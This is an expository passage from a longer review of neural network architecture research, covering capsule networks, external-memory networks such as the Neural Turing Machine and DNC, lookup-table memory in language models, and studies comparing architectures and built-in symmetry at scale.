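### Networks without routing

If agreement helps a capsule network, replacing it with fixed, equal couplings should make the network perform worse. Mitterreiter and colleagues tried this, and on AffNIST equal couplings did better in all 21 of the architectures they list, by three to eight percentage points. They cite three earlier studies that point the same way. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) found that routing algorithms did not improve classification accuracy, and Gu and Tresp (2020) found that removing routing made networks better at handling distorted images. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) examined the differences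 between the two designs one by one, because earlier comparisons had not isolated which components helped. According to Mitterreiter and colleagues, that study found that the components had contradictory effects on different tasks and that capsule networks had no general advantage over a suitable convolutional network.

In Mitterreiter and colleagues' own figures for CIFAR-10, routing beat equal couplings in 19 of 21 architectures and tied in the other two, although they say that equal couplings did better there too. Routing usually led by one to three points, but several networks with three or four routing layers fell to between 13% and 21% accuracy without it. Removing routing therefore did no harm or helped on digits, where capsules had first attracted attention, and did some harm on photographs.

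The original network has no published result on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The best capsule variant that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find reached 60.07% accuracy, compared with 90.88% for the best transformer-based system of the time and 90.02% for the best convolutional one. Those two were among the largest vision systems of their day, so the gap does not measure how much accuracy the capsule structure loses at equal compute.

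### A cost that grows with scale

The original design needs a separate 8 × 16 matrix for every pair of a primary capsule and a digit capsule. With 1,152 primary capsules and 10 digit capsules, that makes about 1.5 million weights. With 1,000 classes, the same layer would need 147 million. A fully connected layer from the same 9,216 numbers to 1,000 class scores would need 9.2 million.

Larger pictures make this worse, because they produce more primary capsules. Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that the original design would need 44 billion weights in this one layer for standard 224-pixel-wide ImageNet pictures. A designer can avoid that figure by shrinking the picture more before the first capsules, as these researchers did in their experiments. But even with 1,152 primary capsules, the votes for 1,000 classes come to about 18 million numbers per picture, and the network has to process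 them again in each round.

Attention also compares every vector with every other, but it uses the same matrices for all of them. For n vectors of length d, Mitterreiter and colleagues estimate that routing takes around n²d² steps and attention around n²d + nd². With 100 vectors of length 64, routing takes about 41 million steps and attention about one million. The ratio, nd/(n + d), rises as the vectors become longer or more numerous.

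### Barham and Isard on the hardware

Capsule networks also ran much more slowly than such counts suggest. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) reports that a convolutional version ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics processors and Google's AI chips, the hardware that almost all machine learning research depends on.

Barham and Isard blame the software as much as the chips. Fast code is hard to write, so engineers hand-tune a small number of *kernels*, routines for common operations such as multiplying two large matrices. No existing kernel fits capsule votes, which use a small matrix for each pair of capsules. Barham and Isard tested tools that generate new kernels automatically on an ordinary convolution, but after an hour's search the generated code was still eight times slower than the tuned version. The best solution for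 capsules was to rearrange the data so that standard kernels could process it, which meant copying and storing about a hundred times more data than the calculation required. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, adds that Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of a convolutional network and a sixteenth of the parameters, but still ran significantly slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

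Barham and Isard conclude that fast but inflexible kernels hinder research on new ideas. Capsules are a good example, and researchers may not have been able to test them fairly on the available hardware. Their mechanism may also simply have been wrong, in which case faster chips would only have helped researchers find this out sooner.

Better engineering made capsule networks faster. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, made training 2.2 times faster with custom kernels. *CapsAcc* (2018) describes a chip design that classified pictures six times faster than a graphics processor and ran the squashing step 172 times faster. These optimizations multiply speed by a constant without changing what a network computes. Their absence therefore cannot explain why, in networks that Mitterreiter and colleagues ran to completion, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell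 from 79% to 43% as layers were added, or why equal couplings beat routing on distorted digits.

The wrong mechanism therefore explains the original design's failure to scale better than hardware limits do. Hardware may still explain why researchers did so little to repair the design, since every experiment was slow and memory ran out early. None of these studies plotted loss against compute for both capsule and convolutional networks, so nobody has measured how their scaling exponents differ.

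### Other ways of routing

Hinton, Sabour and Frosst had already proposed a different mechanism, *EM routing*, in 2018. Each capsule holds a matrix for its pose and a separate number for its activation, instead of using a vector's length to represent activation. The procedure looks for tight clusters among the votes by alternating between two steps. It uses distance to estimate how likely each vote is to belong to each whole, then moves each whole's pose to the weighted average of its votes.

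Capsules also died in these networks. Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023), in *Vanishing Activations*, trained networks with one to ten intermediate capsule layers on five data sets. They compared EM routing with a related Bayesian method and with *self-routing*, in which a small trained layer sets the couplings without checking for agreement. A three-layer EM network reached 98.7% accuracy on handwritten digits. A ten-layer EM network trained on photographs of ten dog breeds began with a mixture of active and inactive capsules, but after 50 passes through the data every capsule was dead. Its accuracy was 11.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

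Self-routing networks held up best, but extra layers did not improve them either. Everett and colleagues suspect this is because all these designs multiply poses by activations at some point, and activations are often small, so less information gets through at every layer. Their networks had no *skip connections*, the shortcuts around layers that made very deep convolutional networks trainable. They cite one study that added such shortcuts to capsule networks and found that accuracy fell less with depth but still did not rise.

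The 2019 *stacked capsule autoencoder* was designed with more emphasis on finding good parts. VentureBeat's *AI capsule system classifies digits with state of the art accuracy* says the system recognises objects from the geometric relationships between their parts, which do not depend on the viewpoint. Like earlier capsule networks, it became known for its results on digits.

### GLOM and the most recent attempts

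Hinton's 2021 proposal, *GLOM*, dropped routing. GLOM has a stack of vectors at every location in the picture, one for each level of the hierarchy, instead of a capsule for each type of part. Locations on the same nose should settle on the same vector at the level of parts, and all locations on the face should share a vector one level up. These islands of identical vectors form the parse tree.

Hinton presented GLOM as an idea without a working system. Five years later, Modi and Rawat (2026) write in *Modern GLOM* that an implementation "has continued to remain elusive". They encode the hierarchy in the angles between vectors for parts and wholes, and show small examples in which a network brings a few vectors to right angles. They leave quantitative results to a later paper. They also report that an earlier system of theirs relied on the mistaken assumption that the layers of a transformer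 naturally encode part-whole hierarchies.

Researchers still use capsules for small problems. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) applies the 2017 routing procedure, nearly unchanged, to sets of 2,633 to 55,244 fruit images, and *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses capsules because they work well on small data sets. *MSPCaps* (2025) introduces another routing method. *Masked Capsule Autoencoders* (2024) improves accuracy by first training the network to fill in hidden parts of images, and leaves large-scale versions to future work.

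*EquiCaps* (Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues, 2025) is a more thorough test. It attaches a capsule layer to a standard convolutional network, uses self-routing instead of routing by agreement, and trains on pairs of rendered views of the same object. Each capsule holds its pose as a 4 × 4 matrix. Equivariance comes from the loss as well as the architecture. The object's rotation between views is recorded during rendering, so the loss can require that the first view's pose matrix, multiplied by that rotation, equal the second view's.

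The capsule network scored 0.78 on predicting rotations, where 1 is perfect, about the same as a network trained with labels for that task alone (0.77). It classified 83.2% of objects correctly, compared with 86.5% for a network trained with class labels. The most informative comparison is with a generic network that learned from pairs of views without labels and also had to predict how the views differed, which scored 0.75 on rotation and 87.4% on classification. On a harder version in which objects also moved, the capsule network predicted movement better than the generic one when both had trained only on rotation (0.60 to 0.50). When Konstantinou and colleagues trained both networks on movement as well, the generic one scored slightly higher (0.64 to 0.62).

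The capsule network did keep an object's pose in a form that people can use. Konstantinou and colleagues rotated an object, multiplied its pose matrix by the inverse rotation, and found that the closest match among the stored views was within five degrees of the original view. This readable pose depends on knowing the exact rotation between training images, which rendering software can supply but ordinary photographs cannot.

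## Networks with an external memory

Arithmetic units and capsules gave fixed functions to the parts of a network that compute. Other researchers gave networks a separate memory, modelled on a computer's, which the networks learned to use through training. An ordinary recurrent network keeps its memory in its activations, so a larger memory requires more units, and the number of weights grows with the square of the number of units. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a network to a table of numbers that can grow without adding any weights. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) presented a more elaborate successor, the *differentiable neural computer* (DNC).

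### One write and one read

In both designs, an ordinary network called the *controller* receives the input one item at a time. It accesses a memory matrix M, whose N rows are the memory's cells, through *read heads* and *write heads*. Each head gives every cell a weight, and its weights add up to at most one. A head doesn't pick a single address the way a computer program does, because gradient descent cannot gradually improve an all-or-nothing choice.

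In one of the DNC's test tasks, the network receives part of the London Underground map as a list of links, such as "from Victoria to Green Park on the Victoria line", and then has to follow a route. To store a link, it first needs a free cell. The system keeps a usage value u between 0 and 1 for each cell, sorts the cells from least to most used, and gives the j-th cell in that order the allocation weight

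aⱼ = (1 − uⱼ) · u₁ · u₂ · … · uⱼ₋₁

With usages of 0.1, 0.9 and 1, the weights are 0.9, 0.01 and 0, so nearly everything goes to the emptiest cell. One gate can replace these weights with the results of a content lookup, which allows the controller to update an existing entry, and another can cancel the write. The controller also outputs a vector v to store and an erase vector e. With write weights w, the j-th number in cell i becomes

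M[i, j] ← M[i, j] · (1 − w[i] · e[j]) + w[i] · v[j]

If w is 1 for the free cell and 0 for the others, and e is all ones, the link from Victoria replaces whatever the cell held. Writing to the cell raises its usage, and a gate on each read head can lower it after the head reads the cell.

The DNC also records the order of its writes in an N × N *temporal link matrix* L. The entry L[i, j] is close to 1 if cell i was the next one written after cell j. Each write weakens the old links of the cells involved and adds a new one:

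L[i, j] ← (1 − w[i] − w[j]) · L[i, j] + w[i] · p[j]

where p[j] is the degree to which cell j was the last one written before this step.

To find out where the Victoria line leads, the controller outputs a key k with the station and line filled in and the destination blank. The read head compares the key with every cell by *cosine similarity*, which is the scalar product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and applies a softmax:

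c[i] = exp(β · cos(k, M[i])) / Σⱼ exp(β · cos(k, M[j]))

The controller sets the key strength β. If one cell matches perfectly and two others have a similarity of zero, the matching cell gets 58% of the weight at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. The head can mix these weights with two other sets, both computed from its previous read weights. Multiplying the previous weights by L shifts them to the cell written next, and multiplying them by the transpose of L shifts them to the cell written before. The head then returns the weighted sum of the cells. In this case the sum is the whole link, including the missing destination, and the controller receives it with the next input.

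The Neural Turing Machine (NTM) of 2014 already had the content lookup and the erase-and-add write. It had no usage values or link matrix, and moved its heads between neighbouring cells instead.

### Results on small tasks

Graves and colleagues trained the NTM to copy random sequences of up to 20 vectors. It then copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes, but on a sequence of 120 it repeated one vector, which pushed all the later ones out of place. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, deteriorated quickly beyond 20. The researchers could write out the algorithm the NTM had learned by watching its heads. It stored each vector in the next cell, returned to the first cell and read the cells in order. The memory made the network legible on this task. But when the NTM had to copy a sequence a given number of times, it could not count past ten repetitions, the maximum in training.

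After training only on random graphs of increasing difficulty, the DNC followed 98.8% of seven-step routes on the Underground map correctly and found 55.3% of the shortest four-step paths. The best LSTM reached 37% accuracy on the first lesson of the easiest graph task, after almost two million examples. On bAbI, a set of 20 types of machine-generated questions about short stories, the DNC's error rate was 3.8%, compared with 7.5% for the best earlier system trained on all the types together.

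That 3.8% came from a single network. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) lists the same work's average over training runs as 16.7%. The tasks were also small. The bAbI stories used 156 different words, and no experiment needed more than 512 memory cells, while Graves and colleagues expected real-world data to require thousands or millions of them.

### The cost of touching every cell

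With soft access, larger memories required much more computation and storage. Each head processes every cell at every step, and a straightforward training program keeps a copy of the whole memory for each step to compute gradients. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) measured how much storage the NTM needed for sequences of 100 steps. It used about 30 megabytes with 64 cells and 29 gigabytes with 64,000. The DNC's link matrix grows even faster, from about 262,000 entries for 512 cells to a trillion for a million cells.

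Rae and colleagues reduced this computation and memory use with *Sparse Access Memory*. Each read uses only the four or eight cells closest to the key, and a search index finds them without checking the rest. Each write goes to the cells just read or to the cell that has gone unused the longest. Because few cells change at each step, the program can store only the changes and undo them one by one when it computes gradients.

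| Cost | NTM | Sparse Access Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one forward and backward pass, one million cells | 12 seconds | 7 milliseconds |
| Memory for 100 training steps, 64,000 cells | 29 GB | 7.8 MB |

The sparse version learned the NTM's tasks at least as well as the original. After training on lists of up to 10,000 items, it could recall items from lists of 200,000. A sparse DNC failed one of the 20 bAbI tasks, while the best dense DNC failed two. The 2016 DNC paper had already described a sparse link matrix that worked as well as the full one in a test. Engineers could therefore fix the quadratic cost.

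Even with sparse access, each step has to wait for the one before, as in other recurrent networks, because what the controller reads at one step is part of its input at the next. This also makes training harder, because gradients have to travel back through the whole chain of steps. A short follow-up on the copying tasks, also called *Neural Turing Machines* (2016), attributes the difficulty of training NTMs to the depth of this chain.

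### Unstable training and faults in the design

The NTM's inventors did not publish their code, and other programmers struggled to reproduce the results. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, found seven public versions. In three, gradients sometimes became undefined, which ended training, and others learned slowly or came without speed figures. The original description left several choices open, including the memory's initial contents, which five of the seven versions set to random numbers. In Collier and Beel's tests, an NTM set up this way failed to learn copying in the time allowed, while setting every cell to 0.000001 worked on all three tasks. With that choice, their NTM trained reliably and learned almost as fast as the official DNC, so at least some of the instability came from details missing from the original description.

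The DNC had faults of its own. Csordás and Schmidhuber examined its activations and found three.

The lookup compares the key with a cell's entire contents, including the part the controller is trying to retrieve. Suppose a cell holds a tag of 1 in one position and data with norm 3 in the others. A key that specifies only the tag has a cosine similarity of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with this cell, even though the tag matches exactly. With 15 untagged cells and β = 5, the right cell gets 24% of the weight. The cell would get 91% if the lookup ignored the data. Csordás and Schmidhuber added a mask that lets the controller exclude the unknown part from the comparison.

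The DNC also frees a cell by lowering its usage value without deleting its contents, so later lookups still find them. The remedy was to wipe the cell. The last fault is that every imprecise write leaves some noise in the link matrix. The noise compounds when the network follows several links in a row, and in one test the network hardly used the links, relying on content lookup instead. Csordás and Schmidhuber added a step that sharpens the weights, and the network then used the links.

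With wiping and sharpening, the network solved a long repeated-copying task that the original could not. On bAbI, masking and wiping cut the average error from 16.9% to 9.5%, but adding sharpening raised it slightly to 11.0%. Csordás and Schmidhuber point out that following the order of writes helps little with these questions, and that another group had removed the links that track this order for bAbI. They also suspected that the original DNC handled short copying tasks by using a different key for each repetition, but they could not easily check, because people cannot readily interpret its keys or the vectors it writes. This task was only slightly harder than the first copying experiment, in which people could interpret what the network was doing.

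### What the transformer kept

Memory networks appeared at about the same time as the NTM and were simpler. Rae and colleagues describe them as loading a passage into memory before the question arrives, one vector per piece of text, and then querying it repeatedly by content. The network learns how to represent the text but does not decide what to store or where. This was a disadvantage on bAbI, where the memory network trained without hints about which sentences mattered failed six tasks and the DNC failed two.

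The transformer's attention divides the work in the same way, since it stores every position and learns only how to represent and look up what is stored. Attention for machine translation existed before the NTM, and Graves and colleagues cite it as a precursor, so the transformer's design can't be credited to the NTM alone. Collier and Beel describe the NTM's addressing as similar to translation attention, with movement between cells added. The transformer omits that movement, along with erasing, allocation and links. It also computes keys and values with separate weights, which avoids the first fault that Csordás and Schmidhuber found.

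Transformers kept soft access. With n words and n memory cells, an NTM head makes n² comparisons, and an attention head that looks only backwards makes about half as many. The important difference is that within a transformer layer, what one position stores does not depend on what another has read. A graphics processor can therefore do all the comparisons together as large matrix multiplications, and since nothing overwrites an entry, training needs no copies of earlier states.

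This history supports lookup by content and a store that can grow without adding weights. It gives much less support to the parts that managed the store, which were also the parts that most resembled a computer. None of these studies compared a DNC with a transformer at equal compute, so we don't know whether learning how to write to the store would help a large model if it were faster to train.

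### Lookup tables inside language models

Attention stores the current text, while a model's general knowledge is in its weights. Since 2019, researchers have moved some of that knowledge into large tables that the model reads but does not change while it runs. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), which cites Rae and colleagues' sparse reads as a precedent, added a table of trained keys and values to a transformer. With one table, a 12-layer model outperformed a 24-layer one and ran twice as fast. The method splits each query in half and compares each half with a short list of half-keys, so two lists of 1,024 can address about a million entries.

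*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) compared models with improved memory tables to other models that used nearly the same compute per token. One of these was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The table below shows scores on two sets of factual questions. The first four models share a 1.3-billion-parameter design.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
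|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| With a table of 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| With a table of 64 million entries | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, ten times the training compute | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

The gains were smaller and less consistent in a larger model with 8 billion parameters outside the table. After a trillion tokens of training, the table raised the TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2 but lowered the score on one of two programming tests from 44.2 to 42.2. Replacing more than about three ordinary layers also made a smaller model worse, so the table can only supplement computation.

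Berges and colleagues say that memory layers had received little attention partly because they run poorly on existing hardware. Their speed is limited by how fast data can be moved, whereas standard chips and software are designed for heavy arithmetic. Capsules had a similar problem, but for memory layers, new code fixed much of it by making lookup six times faster than in the standard version.

The Chinese company DeepSeek removed the search as well. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes its *Engram* module, which uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to convert the last two or three tokens into the numbers of the rows to fetch. These numbers depend only on the text, so the program can fetch the rows in advance from cheaper memory. A table of 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed a model by at most 2.8%. Because the same words can mean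 different things, a gate compares the retrieved vector with the model's current state and reduces the vector's influence if the two do not fit.

Cheng and colleagues took a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion parameters and replaced 17 of its 72 selectable experts with an Engram table of equal size. Both versions used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The table lowered the loss from 1.634 to 1.622 and raised scores on MMLU, a broad exam, from 57.4 to 60.4 and on the reasoning test BBH from 50.9 to 55.9. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gain to the table reducing the work of the early layers. A transformer normally uses several of these layers to assemble a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its words. With Engram, the activations in layer 5 most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model.

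They also varied the table's share at two compute budgets. Loss was lowest at both budgets when the table received 20–25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token. The budgets differ by only a factor of three, too narrow a range to show whether the table improves the scaling exponent or provides a fixed advantage. Either way, this built-in structure beat a strong generic network at equal size and compute, and released models used it within the year.

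*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Engram tables take up 40% of the file of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar layer. *NGM* (2026) lists several more designs of this kind, including LongCat-Flash-Lite, and *MoME* (2026) places the per-layer tables of Google's Gemma 3n in the same family. The tables do not help every model. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the two Metis-1.6 models, says that training closed the gate almost completely, to a value of at most 0.0141, and that the developers removed the table before release. They explain that the models' first layers already combined neighbouring tokens, so the lookup added more noise than information.

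### How much of a table people can read

A table of facts separate from the rest of the model would be useful to an inspector, and some results suggest that Engram comes close to providing one. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, their model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, setting the table to zero cut accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, from 52.4% to 15.6%, though the answers remained well formed.

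Switching off a component shows how much a trained model relies on it, which can be much more than the component adds to the model's performance. Cheng and colleagues compared models of equal size, and the one with the table scored 19.4% on PopQA while the one without it scored 19.2%. The second model had evidently stored nearly as many of these facts elsewhere. They also warn that removing a part the model trained with can disrupt the model in other ways.

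The addresses are easy to read because they are the words of the text. The gate value shows how much each lookup counts. Chen and colleagues studied DeepSeek's tables and, in the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", measured gate values of 0.20 to 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers" and 0.035 on "The". Not all gates are this clear. Cheng and colleagues' model computes eight per token, and they chose the ones that best matched recognisable phrases for their illustrations.

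The contents are harder to interpret. A row belongs to a sequence of words, so different phrasings of one fact may lead to different rows. Unrelated sequences can also share a row, since there are far more sequences than rows. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless changed facts by editing only the table. On one standard set of edits, the model gave the new answer 99.5% of the time, and 97.0% of the time for phrasings of the question not used in the edit. The best other method reached 67.1% on rephrased questions. The score for leaving related facts alone fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%.

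*STEM* (2026) describes a related design that stores one vector per token in each layer. It reports that replacing the vectors for "Spain" with those for "Germany" made the model continue a sentence about Spain much as it would one about Germany. This requires knowing only which word a vector belongs to. Cai and colleagues, however, needed to change a particular fact, and no one could tell which numbers in a row expressed it. They had the model generate several phrasings of each fact, used gradient descent to find a change that produced the new answer, and calculated how to divide that change among the rows involved.

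## Architecture comparisons at growing scale

DeepSeek's researchers tested their lookup tables against a generic network of equal size and compute, but hardly anyone did the same for arithmetic units, capsules or writable memories. Since 2021, however, several groups have trained many architectures under the same conditions, some of them at several scales. Their results show how often a new design beats the standard transformer, and include a kind of built-in structure that kept its advantage as compute grew.

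### Forty changes at one size

By 2021, researchers had published dozens of proposed improvements to the transformer, yet the most widely used language models had adopted very few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried to find out why. They rebuilt more than 40 of the proposals in one codebase at Google and trained nearly all of them with the same settings. They usually kept either the number of parameters or operations close to that of a standard transformer with 223 million parameters. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

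Most of the changes brought no meaningful gain, and some did harm. Many of the successful ones were minor, such as a different non-linear function, which lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Others added parameters, slowed the model down, or came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues were using. That last pattern suggests a gain can depend on code details that published descriptions leave out. Implementation errors are a less likely explanation, because the group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied found them correct.

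Using the same settings for every design may have handicapped those that need unusual ones. Narang and colleagues checked this for the Universal Transformer, which passes its state through the same layers repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations, and only two improved on their first attempt. The best still had a higher loss (2.265) than the standard transformer (2.182) after the same amount of training. The helpful settings cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarged the model, so tuning worked mainly by removing most of the repetition that made the design different.

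### Rankings that change with size

A test at one size cannot show how a design scales. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compares ten architectures trained at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the losses of five of them at four sizes, matched only roughly in compute across architectures. The last column gives the slope of the paper's straight-line fit of performance against compute, where a higher number means faster improvement.

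| Design | Tiny | Base | Large | XL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 0.32 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not trained | 0.25 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 0.23 |

The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, performed slightly better than the standard transformer at small sizes but worse at large ones. Lightweight convolution, which replaces attention with a convolution over neighbouring words, almost matched the standard transformer at the smallest size but was far worse at the largest. The standard transformer improved fastest of all the designs as compute increased, although another design often had lower loss at a given size.

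The slopes are rough estimates. Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps instead of finding the best balance of model size and data for each amount of compute. They also warn that they did a poor job of scaling the largest Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek has since built a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, so a forecast based on the Switch Transformer's low slope would have been wrong.

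A lower loss did not always bring better results on tasks. The MLP-Mixer uses a simpler method than attention to mix tokens in the part of the model that reads the input. As the model grew, its loss fell from 2.15 to 1.61, but its score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell from 65.4 to 57.3.

### The same question at a billion parameters

Five years after the Google study, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated it with newer proposals and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They trained 20 designs with 1.2 billion parameters, including the unmodified baseline, on the same 23 billion tokens with the same training settings. The designs' compute differed by at most 0.13%. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 language tests.

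Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to find out how much results vary by chance. Its accuracy averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Testing 19 changes at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 62% chance of at least one false success, so they also used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each change as the number of tests rises.

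Two improvements passed. *Softpick*, which sets every below-average attention weight to zero, reached 49.2% accuracy, and *HybridNorm*, which changes where the network rescales its activations, reached 49.0%. Five changes were clearly worse than the baseline. The worst replaced the softmax in attention with separate sigmoids, and its accuracy fell to 32.2% although its loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's.

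Zhao and colleagues then trained 13 of the designs at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm's training broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The researchers attribute this to a known instability that gets worse as layers are added, and concede that other settings might have prevented it.

The paper's results at the larger size are more encouraging than its title. Seven promising designs finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Six of them had not passed the corrected test at 1.2 billion. Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline only once at 3 billion, so a baseline score that was low by chance could have inflated all seven gains. But even the smallest gain is more than four times the standard deviation they had measured at 1.2 billion. Small improvements may therefore be fairly common but hard to detect. The ranking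 also changed, with Softpick dropping from first to sixth.

These three studies mostly tested small changes within transformers, few of which give any part of the network an assigned meaning. None tested capsules or a memory that the network writes to. The studies are evidence that a new architecture rarely clearly beats a standard one, whatever the idea behind it, so a structured design would be unlikely to do so even if its structure did no harm.

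### Built-in symmetry and colliding objects

Designers can derive some structure from the problem itself. The laws of motion are the same in every direction, so if someone rotates a scene of colliding objects, the correct prediction rotates with it. An equivariant network f guarantees this for every input x and every rotation, shift or reflection g:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

A generic network has to learn the same regularity from examples. With enough data and compute, one might expect it to catch up.

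Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, tested this on simulated scenes of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding. The networks received the objects' surfaces at two moments and had to predict them at a third. One network was a standard transformer. The other was a transformer whose vectors include groups of 16 numbers that represent positions, directions and rotations, and whose operations all preserve the symmetry. Training budgets ran from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. The fitted scaling laws were

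standard: L(C) = 1.03 · C^(−0.268)

equivariant: L(C) = 0.14 · C^(−0.236)

The equivariant network had roughly half the loss of the standard transformer at every compute budget. The 95% confidence intervals for the two scaling exponents overlap almost completely (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267), so the results are consistent with the same proportional advantage at every scale. With an exponent near 0.25, halving the loss takes about 2⁴ = 16 times as much compute. If the central estimates were exactly right, the standard transformer would overtake the equivariant network at around 10^27 operations, far outside the range tested.

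These figures count theoretical operations. Two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant code used the graphics processors less efficiently. Until someone writes faster code, much of the 16-fold advantage could therefore disappear in practice.

Brehmer and colleagues also varied the amount of training data at a fixed budget of 10^18 operations. With little data, the equivariant network performed much better than a plain transformer. Training the transformer on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the scenes (*data augmentation*) closed this gap when training passed over the data thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead, so more data did not remove the compute advantage of built-in symmetry.

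Both networks contained other built-in structure. Half of the attention heads could attend only to faces of the same object, and the last step moved each object as one rigid body. In early trials, enforcing rigidity improved the predictions substantially. Both constraints rely on a division of the scene into objects. Capsules and slots were supposed to discover such a division, but here the simulator supplied the correct one.

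### Forces between atoms

A second study, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), found a larger effect. Chemists can calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, but the calculations take a lot of computing time, so they train networks to approximate the forces. If a molecule turns, its energy stays the same and the force on each atom turns with it. The study compared four kinds of network trained on this task. In all four, each atom has its own representation, which the network updates using messages from nearby atoms. The networks differ in the geometry built into them.

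| Network | Geometric information it uses | Compute exponent | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 28% |
| MC-EGNN | Distances, and vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed features that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

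The last column is calculated from the exponents, assuming, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh do, that the irreducible loss is zero. A second way of fitting the data gave similar exponents, from 0.146 to 0.392. The networks with more built-in geometry also improved faster when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh plotted the loss against GPU-hours. These results contradict the common view, which Hestness and colleagues' measurements had supported, that a better architecture lowers the loss but doesn't change how quickly it falls with scale.

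The ranking does not isolate the effect of symmetry, however. The last three networks all build in rotational symmetry and differ mainly in how much geometric detail they can represent. The simplest form of symmetry raised the exponent only from 0.142 to 0.173, and the larger gains came with richer features. Within eSEN, allowing more detailed features also improved the exponent.

The generic competitor was also weaker than the one Brehmer and colleagues used. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers, which became unstable in training on this task, so a stable transformer might have narrowed the gap. Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because they searched for good settings for the other three networks but used published settings for eSEN. The scale was modest, with 34 million training molecules and models small enough to fit on one 40-gigabyte graphics processor.

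Nobody has a good explanation for the change in exponent. One theory links the exponent to the number of dimensions in the data, but rotational symmetry removes only three of the 90 degrees of freedom in a system of thirty atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry must do more than reduce the number of dimensions, and they leave the theory to future work.

They also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry through its loss. For every molecule, they added five randomly rotated copies and penalised wrong predictions on those as well. The network learned slightly more from each example, but its compute exponent stayed the same. Each training step took six times as much compute, so the network needed more compute overall to reach the same loss. They tested only this penalty, and another might work better. In a separate experiment with 1% of the data and 100 passes over it,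 augmentation prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead still grew with compute.

### AlphaFold 3 drops equivariance

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, moved in the opposite direction. AlphaFold 2 represented each amino acid by a frame with its own position and orientation, and by the angles of its side chain. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the part that used these frames and angles with a network that starts from random atom positions and gradually corrects them. The new network works directly on coordinates and has no equivariant operations. It learns about rotation from examples, because it receives structures in random orientations during training.

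Abramson and colleagues give two reasons. They had found that removing most of the old component's complexity reduced accuracy only modestly, and its frames and angles were awkward for DNA, drugs and other molecules that are not chains of amino acids. AlphaFold 3 handles nearly all the molecule types in the main public database of structures, and it predicts proteins more accurately than its predecessor.

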